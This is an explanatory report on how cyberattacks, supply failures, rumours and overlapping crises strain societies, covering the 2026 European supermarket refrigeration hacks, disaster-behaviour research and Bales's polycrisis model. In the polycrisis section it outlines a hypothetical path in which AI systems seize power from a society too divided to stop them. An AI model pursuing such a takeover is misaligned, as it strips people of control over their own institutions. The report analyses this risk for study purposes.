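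There is no official figure for how long recovery took. Journal de l'économie's *Cyberattaque sur les systèmes frigorifiques* (2026) estimated early on that restocking would take several days. Regaining control of the equipment could be much quicker. In early November, a butcher's refrigeration unit in Athens was set to 150°C, but a technician regained control in two hours and the meat was saved.

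The Athens incident came during a second wave, which began on the night of 1 November. Sources differ on how many countries were involved. A joint EU statement, summarised in CERT-SE's *EU varnar för cyberincidenter i kyl- och fryssystem* (2026), mentions only several member states. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) listed nine countries in the first days, and a week later *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) put the number at 11 or more.

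This wave covered more countries but far fewer shops. It hit more than 100 establishments, according to The Korea Times' *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026). The Korea Times' *New cyberattack on supermarket fridges sweeps across Europe* (2026) reports trouble at 15 of Carrefour's 700 Belgian stores and at seven of the Swedish chain Coop's 800, and describes a Belgian butcher who lost about €15,000 worth of meat. Attackers also tried to heat cold stores at the French blood service. Staff moved some of the blood to other units, and none of it was damaged.

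Repairs may have limited the harm in November. Sabcobel, a Belgian refrigeration company, said the damage would have been far worse if it had not started updating equipment after the French attack, according to The Week's *Supermarket freezer hacks*. Sabcobel maintains such equipment, so it had an interest in saying this. The evidence that owners reacted afterwards is better. By 5 November, 53 percent fewer controllers of the affected types were visible on the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026).

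France blames the October attack on Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. CERT-FR bases this partly on the attackers' use of the same infrastructure to probe other industrial equipment, with techniques typical of the unit. It also cites traces of Farsi and the fact that a propaganda outlet linked to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October. The overlap in infrastructure and techniques is stronger evidence than the language, which another group could fake. Iran denies involvement, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*. Nobody has publicly established who carried out the November wave.

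### Why AI could expose more old equipment

On the public evidence, AI played at most a minor role in these attacks. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) reports that experts saw no sign of it. Officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said advanced AI "probably would not have been needed", because the attackers used known flaws in old technology. This doesn't rule out that the attackers used AI.

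The NCSC still expects AI to make such attacks more common. Its head, Richard Horne, argues in The Straits Times' *Supermarket fridge attack is just the start, says UK cybersecurity chief* that AI will make it easier to find weaknesses organisations have tolerated for years and exploit them on a huge scale. An attacker has to work out what software a device runs, find a flaw in that version, adapt an attack to it and locate the devices that are still online. If this takes a specialist two weeks for each type of device, they can cover about 26 types a year, or 365 if AI cuts the work to a day.

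Defenders can use AI to look for the same flaws, but finding a flaw in old equipment doesn't fix it. The Danish company Danfoss, which made many of the controllers, said most of the affected ones no longer received updates. Their owners have to replace them or take them off the public internet. Taking them off the internet is cheap and would block an attack from outside, whether or not the attacker used AI.

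British retailers did this in time. Most of them use different controllers from those in France, but in late October a security researcher found a serious flaw in the British ones too. Retailers and officials then took thousands of them offline, according to Cybernews' *Covert operation saves tens of thousands of UK fridges from rogue hackers*. The manufacturer, RDM, said an attacker would first have needed a piece of hardware, so it is unclear how close Britain came to an attack on the French scale. Having different equipment still helped, because a method that worked on hundreds of French shops did not automatically work on British ones.

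The evidence does not yet confirm Horne's forecast. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, notes that experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the surge in known flaws. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), none of the AI use the NCSC had observed in real attacks made a new class of attack possible, which fits Horne's view that AI will multiply familiar attacks.

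### Food that nobody can order

A cyberattack on a distributor can interrupt supplies to thousands of shops without spoiling anything at first. UNFI, an American wholesaler and the main supplier of the Whole Foods chain, discovered intruders in its network on 5 June 2025 and shut down some of its systems. Its warehouses were full, but it couldn't process orders normally, and gaps appeared on shelves. UNFI took about three weeks to restore its main systems and estimated its lost sales at $350 million to $400 million. That is several times the likely French losses from the refrigeration attack, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because much of what UNFI failed to sell was still edible and shoppers could buy similar food from its competitors.

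Shoppers in most places also had alternatives when hackers disrupted ordering at the Co-op, a British supermarket chain, in spring 2025. The exceptions were remote communities, including some Scottish islands where the Co-op is the main food shop, and the chain gave these communities priority for deliveries. It lost £206 million in revenue.

Small suppliers are less able to withstand delays. In May 2025, a cyberattack forced Peter Green Chilled, a company that stores and transports fresh food for British supermarkets, to stop taking new orders. One supplier couldn't get its stock out of the company's warehouse to shops and feared losing up to £100,000, according to Computer Weekly's *Retail cyber attacks hit food distributor Peter Green Chilled*. A fault in ordering software can thus cause fresh food to spoil, though more slowly than a broken freezer would.

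There is no public evidence that AI made a difference in any of these three attacks, but it could in similar ones. The Co-op's attackers reportedly got in by tricking someone into resetting an employee's password, and a synthetic voice could help with that.

### Empty shelves and hunger

Large-scale hunger means many people can't get enough food for weeks or months, which can happen even where food is on sale. One empty supermarket doesn't make a family go hungry if they have food at home or another shop nearby.

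The economist Amartya Sen argued that the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people, happened because the price of rice rose far beyond what rural labourers earned. He estimated that Bengal had more food that year than in 1941, when there was no famine. Some historians think the harvest was worse than Sen's figures suggest, but the poorest still died in much greater numbers than people who could afford food. Mass unemployment from AI could therefore cause hunger in a country with enough food if its government didn't replace the lost wages.

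A worldwide loss of industry would threaten harvests. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024), Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how crop yields would change if severe damage to electrical grids, for example from a solar storm or cyberattacks, stopped industry everywhere. They fitted a statistical model that predicts present-day yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat worldwide from industrial inputs (fertiliser, pesticides, machinery and irrigation), climate and soil. They then reduced the industrial inputs in the model and calculated the new yields.

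If farmers rationed the remaining stocks of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, yields would fall by an estimated 15 to 37 percent in the first year, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, yields would be an estimated 35 to 48 percent lower than today. Some regions of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75 percent, while most African countries would lose less because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

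The model treats a farm that loses its machinery like one that never had much. Its estimates may be too optimistic for the first years, since a farmer in Iowa has no oxen and little experience of weeding by hand, and too pessimistic for later years, when people could switch crops and many more of them could work in the fields. Moersdorf and colleagues also don't estimate how likely such a loss is. Power grids across the world would have to be damaged for months or years, but the power cuts caused by cyberattacks so far have lasted hours.

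If crop yields fell by 40 percent, people could still get about as many calories as they do now by eating everything that was left. Emily Cassidy and colleagues (2013) calculated that people directly eat about 55 percent of the calories in the world's crops, while 36 percent feeds animals and the rest goes to fuel and other industrial uses. Meat, milk and eggs return only about 4 of the 36, so people end up with 59 of every 100 calories grown. Eating the whole of the smaller harvest would give them 60. This rough calculation assumes that people could move grain from farming regions to cities. Without diesel, electricity or working payments they mostly couldn't, so transport failures might kill more people than the smaller harvest.

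Food can also become too expensive long before it runs out. In *Rising Food Prices, Food Price Volatility, and Social Unrest* (2015), the economist Marc Bellemare tested whether this leads to violence, using monthly world food prices from 1990 to 2011 and counts of news stories about food riots. Riots can also raise prices by disrupting farms and transport, so a simple comparison could mislead. Bellemare therefore used only the price changes that could be predicted from the number of natural disasters, because disasters such as droughts can raise grain prices but aren't caused by riots.

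Higher food prices led to more unrest but larger price swings did not, which suggests that people riot because food is expensive rather than because its price is unpredictable. The method works only if disasters affect unrest through food prices alone, but a flood can also cause unrest because the government handled it badly. News stories are also an imperfect measure of unrest, because newspapers may report more food riots when food prices are already in the news.

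The refrigeration attacks were far too small to set off this process. French households spend roughly half a billion euros a day on food, so the October losses were worth well under one day's purchases. A long interruption to fertiliser or grain exports would be more dangerous, especially in poor countries. The average household in Nigeria spends more than half its budget on food, so if food prices rise by 30 percent, it needs over 15 percent more money to buy the same things as before.

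## How people behave when services fail

Disaster researchers have mostly found that people help each other in a crisis, though there are well-documented exceptions. Many people instead expect a long blackout or food shortage to turn neighbours against each other within days. If they were right, almost any serious interruption to essential services could lead to violence.

### Mutual help and panic

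The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli co-founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963. Its researchers visited the sites of hundreds of earthquakes, floods, storms and explosions to interview survivors and officials. In *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities* (2008), Quarantelli concluded that panic is very rare, that looting is unusual after natural disasters in developed countries, and that survivors do most of the early rescue work themselves.

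Quarantelli used "panic" to mean flight in which people are so frightened that they ignore everyone else. People who run from a burning building but still hold the door for each other are not panicking in this sense. Panic tends to occur when people think they are about to be trapped, see the way out closing and expect no help. A blackout may create those conditions in a crowded underground station, but not across a whole city.

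Neighbours are useful rescuers because they are already there and know who lives where. After the Kobe earthquake in Japan in 1995, about 35,000 people needed rescuing from collapsed buildings. By one widely used estimate, relatives and neighbours rescued nearly 80 percent of them, and police, firefighters and soldiers rescued the rest.

Survivors may remember themselves as calmer and kinder than they were, and researchers can't interview those who died. But the same pattern appears in events reconstructed from many witnesses. Norris Johnson studied statements about a 1977 nightclub fire in Kentucky that killed 165 people, and found that most people kept helping their friends and families even as the danger grew.

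### False reports of disorder

*Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) concluded that the media greatly exaggerated the looting and lawlessness after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, first by describing it as civil unrest and later by comparing it to urban warfare. The paper examined two weeks of coverage in three newspapers. News reports of murders, gang violence and snipers had made the disaster seem to contradict the findings above.

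Some of the worst stories were certainly false. Officials had heard there were 200 bodies in the Superdome, a stadium where thousands of people had taken shelter. They found six, and none were murder victims.

The extent of looting is less clear. According to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists, Tierney and colleagues noted that no data then showed large-scale looting, but that nobody had yet compared crime before and after the storm. Kelly Frailing and Dee Wood Harper later made that comparison and found that the burglary rate had risen steeply. Some people took food and water from closed shops because they had no other way to get them, which is very different from stealing televisions.

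The exaggeration also caused harm. Two days after the storm hit, while people were still trapped in flooded houses, the mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and deal with looters. Police from neighbouring Gretna turned back people trying to leave New Orleans on foot across a bridge. On another bridge, officers responding to a report of gunfire shot six unarmed people, killing two.

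A similar mistake interrupted relief work in North Carolina after Hurricane Helene in 2024. Federal workers left one county because of a report that truckloads of armed militia were hunting them, but the sheriff found only one armed man, who had acted alone. People were angry at the relief agency partly because of false stories online. Watford's *Outages, alerts new fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* describes claims that the government had created or steered the storm. Convincing AI-made videos of riots that never happened could make such mistakes more common.

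### New York in 1977 and 2003

On the evening of 13 July 1977, lightning strikes set off a blackout in New York that lasted up to 25 hours. Looters and vandals damaged more than 1,600 shops, people lit over 1,000 fires, and police arrested about 3,800 people. On 14 August 2003 the city lost power again, for up to 29 hours. There was a little looting, but police made about 850 arrests for all crimes during the first night, fewer than on a normal summer day.

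The 1977 and 2003 blackouts lasted about equally long, so duration can't explain the difference. Unemployment explains little by itself, because it was about 10 percent in 1977 and still 8 percent in 2003. But the city had almost gone bankrupt two years before the 1977 blackout, and had cut services and laid off thousands of police officers. In 1977 it had more than twice as many murders as in 2003 and about a quarter fewer police officers per resident.

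The time of day also mattered. The 1977 blackout began at about 9:30 in the evening, after most shopkeepers had locked up and gone home. In 2003 the power failed shortly after four in the afternoon, so shopkeepers could pull down their shutters and stand guard before dark.

Robert Curvin and Bruce Porter interviewed people about the looting during New York's 1977 blackout for their book *Blackout Looting!* (1979). They found that experienced criminals started within minutes, teenagers joined them, and many law-abiding residents followed after shops had been broken into. This fits Granovetter's model, in which people join a riot once enough others have. A few dozen determined thieves may therefore matter more than the mood of the whole city, particularly if police can't stop them in the first hour.

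Most of the looting was in poor neighbourhoods, although the whole city had lost power at the same time. This is better evidence than the comparison with 2003 that local conditions matter, because the hour, the weather and the mayor were the same everywhere. It doesn't show that the looting was a protest, and looters also robbed Black-owned shops, which rioters in the 1960s had often spared.

### Looting after Chile's earthquake

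A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck Chile early on 27 February 2010 and killed more than 500 people. In Concepción, the largest city near the epicentre, people lost electricity, water and phone service, and the supermarkets stayed shut. Crowds began breaking into shops that day. They took food and nappies, but some people also took washing machines and televisions. The president put the army in charge of public order only the next day, and troops then enforced a curfew.

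Residents also helped each other, partly out of fear. When rumours spread that mobs were coming to rob homes, neighbours built barricades and kept watch with sticks and guns, though most of the raids they feared never came. Jorge García Hombrados (2020) found that, despite the looting during the emergency, the areas hit hardest had less property crime than would otherwise be expected for several years afterwards, apparently because neighbours had grown closer and kept working together to prevent it.

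The table compares conditions that might explain the three outcomes.

| Condition | New York, 1977 | New York, 2003 | Concepción, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing grievance | Severe cuts and poverty | Milder | Wide inequality |
| Policing | Depleted force | Larger force, with new emergency plans | Overwhelmed police, late army |
| Expected duration | Probably a day or so | Probably a day or so | Unknown, perhaps weeks |
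| Trust in relief | Little relief needed | Little relief needed | Low, as food and water were slow to arrive |
| Looting | Widespread | Isolated | Widespread |

Weak policing is the only condition in the table that both clearly separates the two cases of widespread looting from the calm one and has strong evidence from elsewhere, such as police strikes. But grievance fits almost as well. The cases show that a blackout doesn't always lead to looting and that looting doesn't require a long blackout, but three cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes. Even if each of the four conditions were simply present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations.

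A later Chilean earthquake, of magnitude 8.2, provides slightly more evidence about policing. After it hit the north of the country in April 2014, the government sent soldiers within hours, and there was little looting. But the damage was also far smaller than in the earlier earthquake, so people had less reason to loot.

### When help is slow to arrive

Disaster sociology mostly describes events in which services return within days and undamaged places nearby send food, fuel and rescuers. Quarantelli used the word "catastrophe" for something worse, in which most of a region is in ruins, local officials can't do their jobs and neighbouring towns need help too. He accepted that mass looting was more likely in a catastrophe, and gave the example of the Caribbean island of St Croix, where many people, including some police officers, looted shops after Hurricane Hugo in 1989. The island was isolated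 and already had deep inequality, high crime and ineffective police. SSRC's *Finding and Framing Katrina* likewise warns that Katrina is hard to compare with other disasters.

Longer blackouts have led to widespread looting in some places but not in others. Most of Venezuela lost power in March 2019, during an economic collapse, when many people were already short of food. On about the fourth day, looting broke out in Maracaibo, the second-largest city, and a business federation counted more than 500 looted premises. Puerto Rico had a much longer blackout after Hurricane Maria in September 2017. In a survey by Nishant Kishore and colleagues (2018), households had gone without electricity for an average of 84 days by the end of the year. There was some looting early on but no lasting loss of public order.

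Puerto Rico received food, fuel and troops from the mainland after Hurricane Maria, though slowly. There was no mass violence, but an official estimate attributes about 3,000 deaths to the hurricane and the six months after it. Interrupted medical care was a major cause, which shows that a long failure of services can kill people even when they behave well.

No modern case shows how people would behave if most of the world lost essential services at once and no help could come from outside. People may behave well in ordinary disasters partly because they expect that help.

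### How sensible stockpiling empties shelves

People who would never loot a shop may still have good reason to stockpile. Suppose two households rely on a shop that has 14 bags of rice until its next delivery, and each household needs seven. Stockpiling costs a household $5 in storage and waste, while finding the shelf empty is as bad as losing $50. If only one household stockpiles, it buys all 14 bags. If both try to, each gets seven. The first household's losses are then:

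| First household | Second buys as usual | Second stockpiles |
|---|---|---|
| Buys as usual | $0 | $50 |
| Stockpiles | $5 | $5 |

Both households do best if neither stockpiles. But if q is the chance that the second one will, buying as usual costs the first household an average of q × $50, compared with $5 for stockpiling. Stockpiling is therefore the better choice if

q > 5/50 = 10 percent.

A household will act on a rumour it doesn't believe if it thinks there is more than a one in ten chance that its neighbour will act on it. A false rumour can therefore cause a shortage even if nobody believes it.

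Bank runs work the same way. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig (1983) showed that a sound bank can fail if its customers expect each other to withdraw their money, because the bank has lent most of it out and can't get it back at once. Deposit insurance helps because customers who wait no longer risk losing their savings. A shop can similarly limit each household to seven bags, which guarantees some will be left for later customers.

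The timing of stockpiling matters as much as the amount. If every household bought three extra days of food in one week, shops would have to sell 43 percent more food than usual. Spreading the same purchases over ten weeks would raise sales by about 4 percent, and people would have less reason to rush to the shops in an emergency. Shoppers often wait until an emergency is close. Grist's *Panic buying ahead of the winter storm isn’t preparedness* describes images of bare shelves from North Carolina to New York City before Winter Storm Fern in early 2026. People who can't afford to stock up in advance are the most likely to find nothing left.

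### The blackout rumour of November 2026

In autumn 2026, posts on social media warned that the United States would lose power for 90 days from 17 November. The 90-day figure came from FORTRESS America, a programme the Pentagon had set up in September so that military bases could operate for at least that long if civilian power and supplies failed. The date came from a planned test of the national emergency alert system. *Emergency alert test today is real. A blackout is not* explains that the test would interrupt television and radio for about a minute, and that the law requires one at least every three years.

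Ukraine's official centre for countering disinformation dealt with a version of the rumour about a worldwide cyberattack. It said people create such stories by inventing a disaster, giving it an exact date and then supporting it with real but unrelated events, according to Telegraf's *Чи зникне інтернет 17 листопада* (2026). Many real events could have been used in this way. Britain and the EU had just advised households to keep three days of supplies, and the run of outages, which had separate technical causes, began on 12 November.

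Some people also made things up. Watford describes an altered video in which President Trump appeared to announce the blackout, posted by an account that was encouraging people to buy cryptocurrency before the emergency. Hindustan Times' *‘Blackout’ conspiracy theories spread amid planned emergency alert system test* (2026) quotes a message claiming that the internet would shut down for three months while an advanced AI system repaired it. Fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks probably made the blackout rumour more believable, but there is no good evidence that AI started it. Grok, an AI chatbot, correctly told users that no blackout was planned.

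Officials repeatedly denied the rumour. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wrote that there was no secret emergency. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that the outages were linked, according to CBS News' *Costco sees surge in panic buying after string of tech outages*. Vice President JD Vance told Americans not to build bunkers or rush to stock up, but said they had to be prepared for everything.

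These denials were accurate, but they may not have persuaded people who already suspected a cover-up, since officials would also deny a real secret emergency. Stronger evidence came on 17 November, when the test ran and the power stayed on. Even then, IBTimes UK reported, posts gave a new deadline of 3 December, which was only the backup date for the test. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, told Watford that a post going viral doesn't show that many people believe it, and that most such theories fade.

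### What Americans bought

Purchases are better evidence than posts, because people had to spend money. In the four weeks to 1 November, sales of water purification tablets were up 154 percent from a year earlier and sales of disinfecting wipes were up 72 percent, according to CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters*. The buying started before the outages, so the rumour and the official advice to keep supplies are more likely causes.

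The outages may have added to an increase in spending on emergency supplies that had already begun. Antena 3 cites card data showing that spending on emergency-supply brands from 12 to 17 November was about 400 percent higher than on the same days in 2025, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the outages from the earlier increase. *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream* (Lotz, 2026) reports a similar figure of 450 percent from Survival Frog, a survival-gear shop, but the shop's comparison starts in October.

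These increases are large partly because few people normally buy such things. Sales at Costco, a warehouse chain where many people stocked up, changed much less. Excluding the effects of petrol prices, its US sales in November were 8.7 percent higher than a year earlier, according to RTTNews' *Costco Wholesale Sales, Comps Rise In November, Q1* (2026). On the same measure, Costco (2026) reported growth of 8.0 percent for September, of which about half a percentage point came from a late public holiday. Stocking up may therefore have added around one percentage point to November's growth.

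Analysts at the investment firm Mizuho had expected a much bigger effect. They estimated that Costco's growth reached 11 to 12 percent in late October and stayed there into early November, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Panic buying hits Costco as technology outages fuel fears of widespread disruptions*. Either the estimate was too high or the surge faded within weeks. Walmart also saw more demand for soup and water, but an analyst told CBS News that the increase was too small to matter to the company's overall sales.

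Individual shoppers' stories were more dramatic. KJZZ's *Being a prepper once came with a stigma* (2026) describes a video of a Costco in Utah with only a few boxes of generators left, and a man in Maine who said that ready-made military meals had doubled in price on Amazon. Both accounts may be true, but they come from people who make videos about preparing for emergencies, and one thinly stocked shop is weak evidence about the rest of the country.

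Some products ran short. On 15 November, 21 of the 26 more expensive generators on Costco's website had sold out, and the emergency-supply company Ready America ran low on purification tablets. But reports of the buying describe no violence and no lasting shortage of food. Gun sales in October were about 8 percent higher than a year earlier, though October was before the outages and during a tense election campaign.

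Shops kept receiving deliveries, and the main services came back within a few days, so shoppers never had to compete for essentials. Nik Modi, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, thought a cyberattack on critical infrastructure could turn this deliberate stocking up into panic buying within days, according to The Straits Times' *‘Doomsday prepping’ spikes in US as tech outages drive shopper paranoia* (2026).

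## How breakdown weakens the response to further dangers

A country whose services or institutions were already failing would find a new emergency much harder to handle, because its government, organisations and public would be less able to act together against it. An epidemic, a war or a dangerous AI system could then do more harm than it otherwise would.

### Bales's polycrisis model

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. *The Causal Mechanisms of Global Polycrisis* (2023) traces the idea to the work of Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern in the 1990s. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, later used the word for Europe's simultaneous troubles over migration, finance and Brexit, and Bales applies the idea to AI.

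Bales starts from several assumptions about the coming decades and does not try to prove them. The first is that power stays spread among many governments, companies and other human institutions. Bales also assumes that change is fast enough to cause harm but slow enough for people to follow, at least with help from AI tools. AI is assumed to become far more capable, and central to the economy, research and war, but no AI agent pursues its goal without limit, as the imaginary machine does when it conquers the world to make more paperclips. These assumptions exclude the best-known takeover scenarios so that Bales can ask whether a catastrophe might develop without them.

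He then makes three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentrated wealth.
2. These harms will interact, and together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Invented numbers can illustrate the second claim. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would normally kill 100 people, and an epidemic would kill 1,000 if the hospitals were working. If both happen at once and 3,000 people die, the interaction between them accounts for the other 1,900 deaths.

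Bales gives a few examples of harms that worsen each other directly. Hackers could steal the designs of AI-developed weapons, and people alienated by inequality might believe disinformation more readily. But he relies mainly on a more general mechanism, in which some harms make a society less able to deal with all the others. He describes four ways this could happen.

Unemployment and inequality could damage the social contract, the understanding that people accept the system because it gives them a fair share. Bales draws on Turchin's theory of frustrated elites and on similar work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Turchin's theory is hard to prove wrong, so this part of the model has the same weakness.

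Besides overloading particular offices, AI harms could exhaust the people and money that a society needs for other problems. Bales's example is COVID-19, which at its peaks left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Hospitals were also slow to recover. England's hospital waiting list, already growing before the pandemic, rose from about 4.6 million cases to a peak of nearly 7.8 million in September 2023. Repeated disasters may also leave people too weary or defeatist to use the resources they still have.

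Rich and powerful people might do little about these harms because they can avoid many of them, for example by paying for private hospitals and living in gated communities. Of the four arguments, this is the least convincing for shared infrastructure, because even a billionaire with a private generator relies on the same air traffic control system as everyone else. It is also hard to reconcile with the social contract argument, in which elites are the targets of unrest, although they might feel safe until the unrest reached them.

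Disinformation and rapid change could leave people with less shared knowledge. If they can't agree on what has gone wrong, they will struggle to agree on a remedy.

Bales sees three possible endpoints. A few rulers, companies or countries could gain extreme power and keep it. People could hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody controlled the overall result. Or AI systems could seize power from a society too divided to notice the danger or stop them, even if they would have failed against a healthy one. He also mentions in a footnote that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war. This claim is more modest than his third one and doesn't depend on whether separate harms can add up to an existential catastrophe.

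He argues only that this model is plausible enough to deserve study, much as NASA examines ways a space mission could fail without predicting that it will. He also sets aside AI's benefits, such as better cyber defence and more capable governments, so the model can't show whether AI would reduce a society's capacity on balance. But researchers can test its central mechanism without AI, because societies have faced overlapping emergencies before.

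### Trust and the spread of COVID-19

Distrust should be especially harmful in an epidemic, because staying at home or getting vaccinated protects strangers as well as oneself. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) looked for conditions that could explain why infection and death rates varied so much between 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021.

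The researchers first adjusted each country's estimated infection rate for season, altitude, population density, national income and likely past exposure to similar viruses. They then tested 28 indicators, one at a time, against the remaining differences. These included trust in government and interpersonal trust, the share of survey respondents who say that most people can be trusted. With 28 tests, one or two would probably look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold, so the researchers used a much stricter one of 0.18 percent.

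Countries with more trust had fewer infections. If the relationship is causal, raising interpersonal trust in every country to at least the 75th percentile would have prevented about 40 percent of infections worldwide (uncertainty range 24 to 51 percent). For trust in government, the figure is about 13 percent (6 to 18 percent). Neither kind of trust predicted the share of infected people who died, which depended much more on age.

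Official scores for pandemic preparedness did not predict infections or deaths, and neither did measures of government effectiveness and state fragility. The study therefore supports Bales's concern about distrust more than his concern about weak states.

Bollyky and colleagues stress that they did not design the study to identify causes. They tested each indicator separately, and low interpersonal trust tends to go with inequality and corruption, so the link with trust may partly reflect something else. Inequality is a weak explanation, since it had no significant link with infections. Some of the trust surveys also took place during the pandemic, so a badly handled outbreak could have reduced trust, rather than low trust making the outbreak worse. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* avoids that problem by using surveys from 2002 to 2018, and it still finds lower mortality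 where people trusted each other more, though this is also only a correlation.

Poor records also make the benefit of preparedness harder to measure. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* finds that better prepared countries kept more complete data. A country that counts its cases properly looks worse than one that misses them. Bollyky and colleagues corrected for under-reporting, but if they corrected too little, their results could understate the benefit of being prepared.

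The most plausible explanation for the link is that people follow health advice more readily when they trust the adviser and expect others to follow it. More trusting countries had higher vaccination rates, for example. But the link with infections appeared in the first ten months, before vaccines were widely available, so vaccination can't fully explain it. The 40 percent figure is much less certain than the direction of the effect. If it is roughly right, though, damage to trust between strangers, for instance from voice-cloning fraud, could matter more in an epidemic than distrust of the government.

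### Ebola and other diseases

When Ebola spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014 and 2015, health services there still had to deal with malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. But clinics closed or switched to treating Ebola patients, and many people stayed away for fear of infection.

Alyssa Parpia and colleagues (2016) used models of these three diseases to estimate that a 50 percent reduction in access to care would have caused about 10,600 extra deaths in the three countries. Ebola itself killed about 11,300 people. The indirect toll may therefore have been almost as large as the direct one, although the indirect figure is a model estimate with a wide uncertainty range.

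Ebola also left fewer health workers to treat patients afterwards. David Evans, Markus Goldstein and Anna Popova (2015) estimated that Ebola killed about 8 percent of Liberia's doctors, nurses and midwives and about 7 percent of Sierra Leone's. Both countries already had very few health workers, partly because of earlier civil wars.

This supports Bales's mechanism more strongly than the comparison of trust levels does, because the path from one emergency to the other is clear. A patient with malaria dies because the clinic is closed. The same overlap of emergencies would probably do less damage in a rich country with more staff and better reserves.

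### A model of damage and repair

The loss of health workers suggests how a decline could feed on itself, since the people who would repair a damaged system are part of it. A simple model with invented numbers shows what could follow. Let x be the share of a society's capacity that still works, from 0 to 1. In each period, x changes by

r × x × (1 − x) − s,

where r is the speed of repair and s is the new damage. Repair depends on x because working institutions carry it out, and on 1 − x because only damaged capacity needs it. It is therefore fastest when half the capacity works, but even then it can't exceed r/4 per period.

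With r = 0.4, the results are:

| New damage per period (s) | Level where capacity settles | Level below which it collapses | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.036 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.064 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.084 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.096 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Above 0.1 | None | Always collapses | None |

Raising the damage from 0.064 to 0.096 lowers the settled level by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, but it shrinks the gap, the largest sudden loss the society can absorb, by two-thirds. Someone who looked only at how well the society was working would therefore miss most of the danger.

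Suppose a disaster then destroys 0.3 of capacity. A society at 0.8 drops to 0.5 and recovers, but one at 0.6 drops to 0.3, where damage exceeds repair. At first it loses only about 0.01 per period, which might look like stability, but after ten periods it has no capacity left.

The timing of disasters matters for the same reason. When s is 0.064, a society can survive a 0.35 drop in capacity and, once it has recovered, another of the same size. If both drops come at once, capacity falls from 0.8 to 0.1 and never recovers. Together, the two disasters do far more harm than the sum of their separate effects, as Bales's second claim requires.

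The tipping point exists only because the model assumes that a society repairs itself. If outsiders did all the repairs, at a rate of r × (1 − x), there would be no collapse level. Capacity would settle at 0.84 with the lower damage and 0.76 with the higher, however far it had fallen. Most real disasters combine self-repair with outside help. For example, foreign doctors came to Liberia, and soldiers from elsewhere ended the disorder in Espírito Santo. The self-repair version fits best when all societies are in trouble at once and have no help to spare.

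Homer-Dixon (2025), in *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5*, describes a more detailed model that combines a very large number of judgements about how 11 global systems affect each other. It covers many more connections than a single equation can, but its results depend on whether those judgements are right. Nobody has measured r or s for a real society, so the simple model can't show how close any country is to collapse.

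### Inspections, agreements and incident reports

Governing AI also takes working institutions and some trust. Inspectors need access to data centres, governments need to believe each other's promises, and companies need to admit when something has gone wrong.

Unrelated crises can end inspections, as happened under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia invaded Ukraine before they resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, and the following February it suspended its participation in the treaty. Inspections of AI projects could be even more fragile, because a government at war would be reluctant to show a rival the computers that help run its army.

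A weak state can also undermine an agreement it signed in good faith. If it can't collect taxes or enforce court orders, it probably can't make a powerful AI company obey a limit on training. Other governments would then have reason to doubt its promises even if they trusted its leaders.

Incident reporting is vulnerable to social breakdown because people who report take a risk. American pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the regulator that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports in confidence, which partly solved the problem. An AI company likewise has less reason to describe a dangerous failure if it expects lawsuits or hostile politicians. Other companies may then repeat the failure.

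The outages of November 2026 showed how hard it can be to establish what happened even when the government is functioning. Marcus Rogers, a computer forensics specialist at Purdue, complained that companies ruled out cyberattacks while admitting they didn't yet know the cause. He told reporters that some might be saying little for fear of shareholder lawsuits (L.A. Times, *‘It’s not fine’*, 2026).

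Cabinet secretaries also gave conflicting impressions. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the aviation regulator's AI planning tool could not possibly have played a part in the halt to flights. A day later, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that advanced AI running on old systems had caused the outages, citing someone in the technology industry whom he would not name (Freedom Bunker's *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses* (2026)).

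Rob Karas, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, said his team had compared that week's outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found only a slight increase, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). This is good evidence against a general wave of failures. It doesn't rule out a link between the few large ones, because a simple count can treat a nationwide halt to flights the same as a minor fault.

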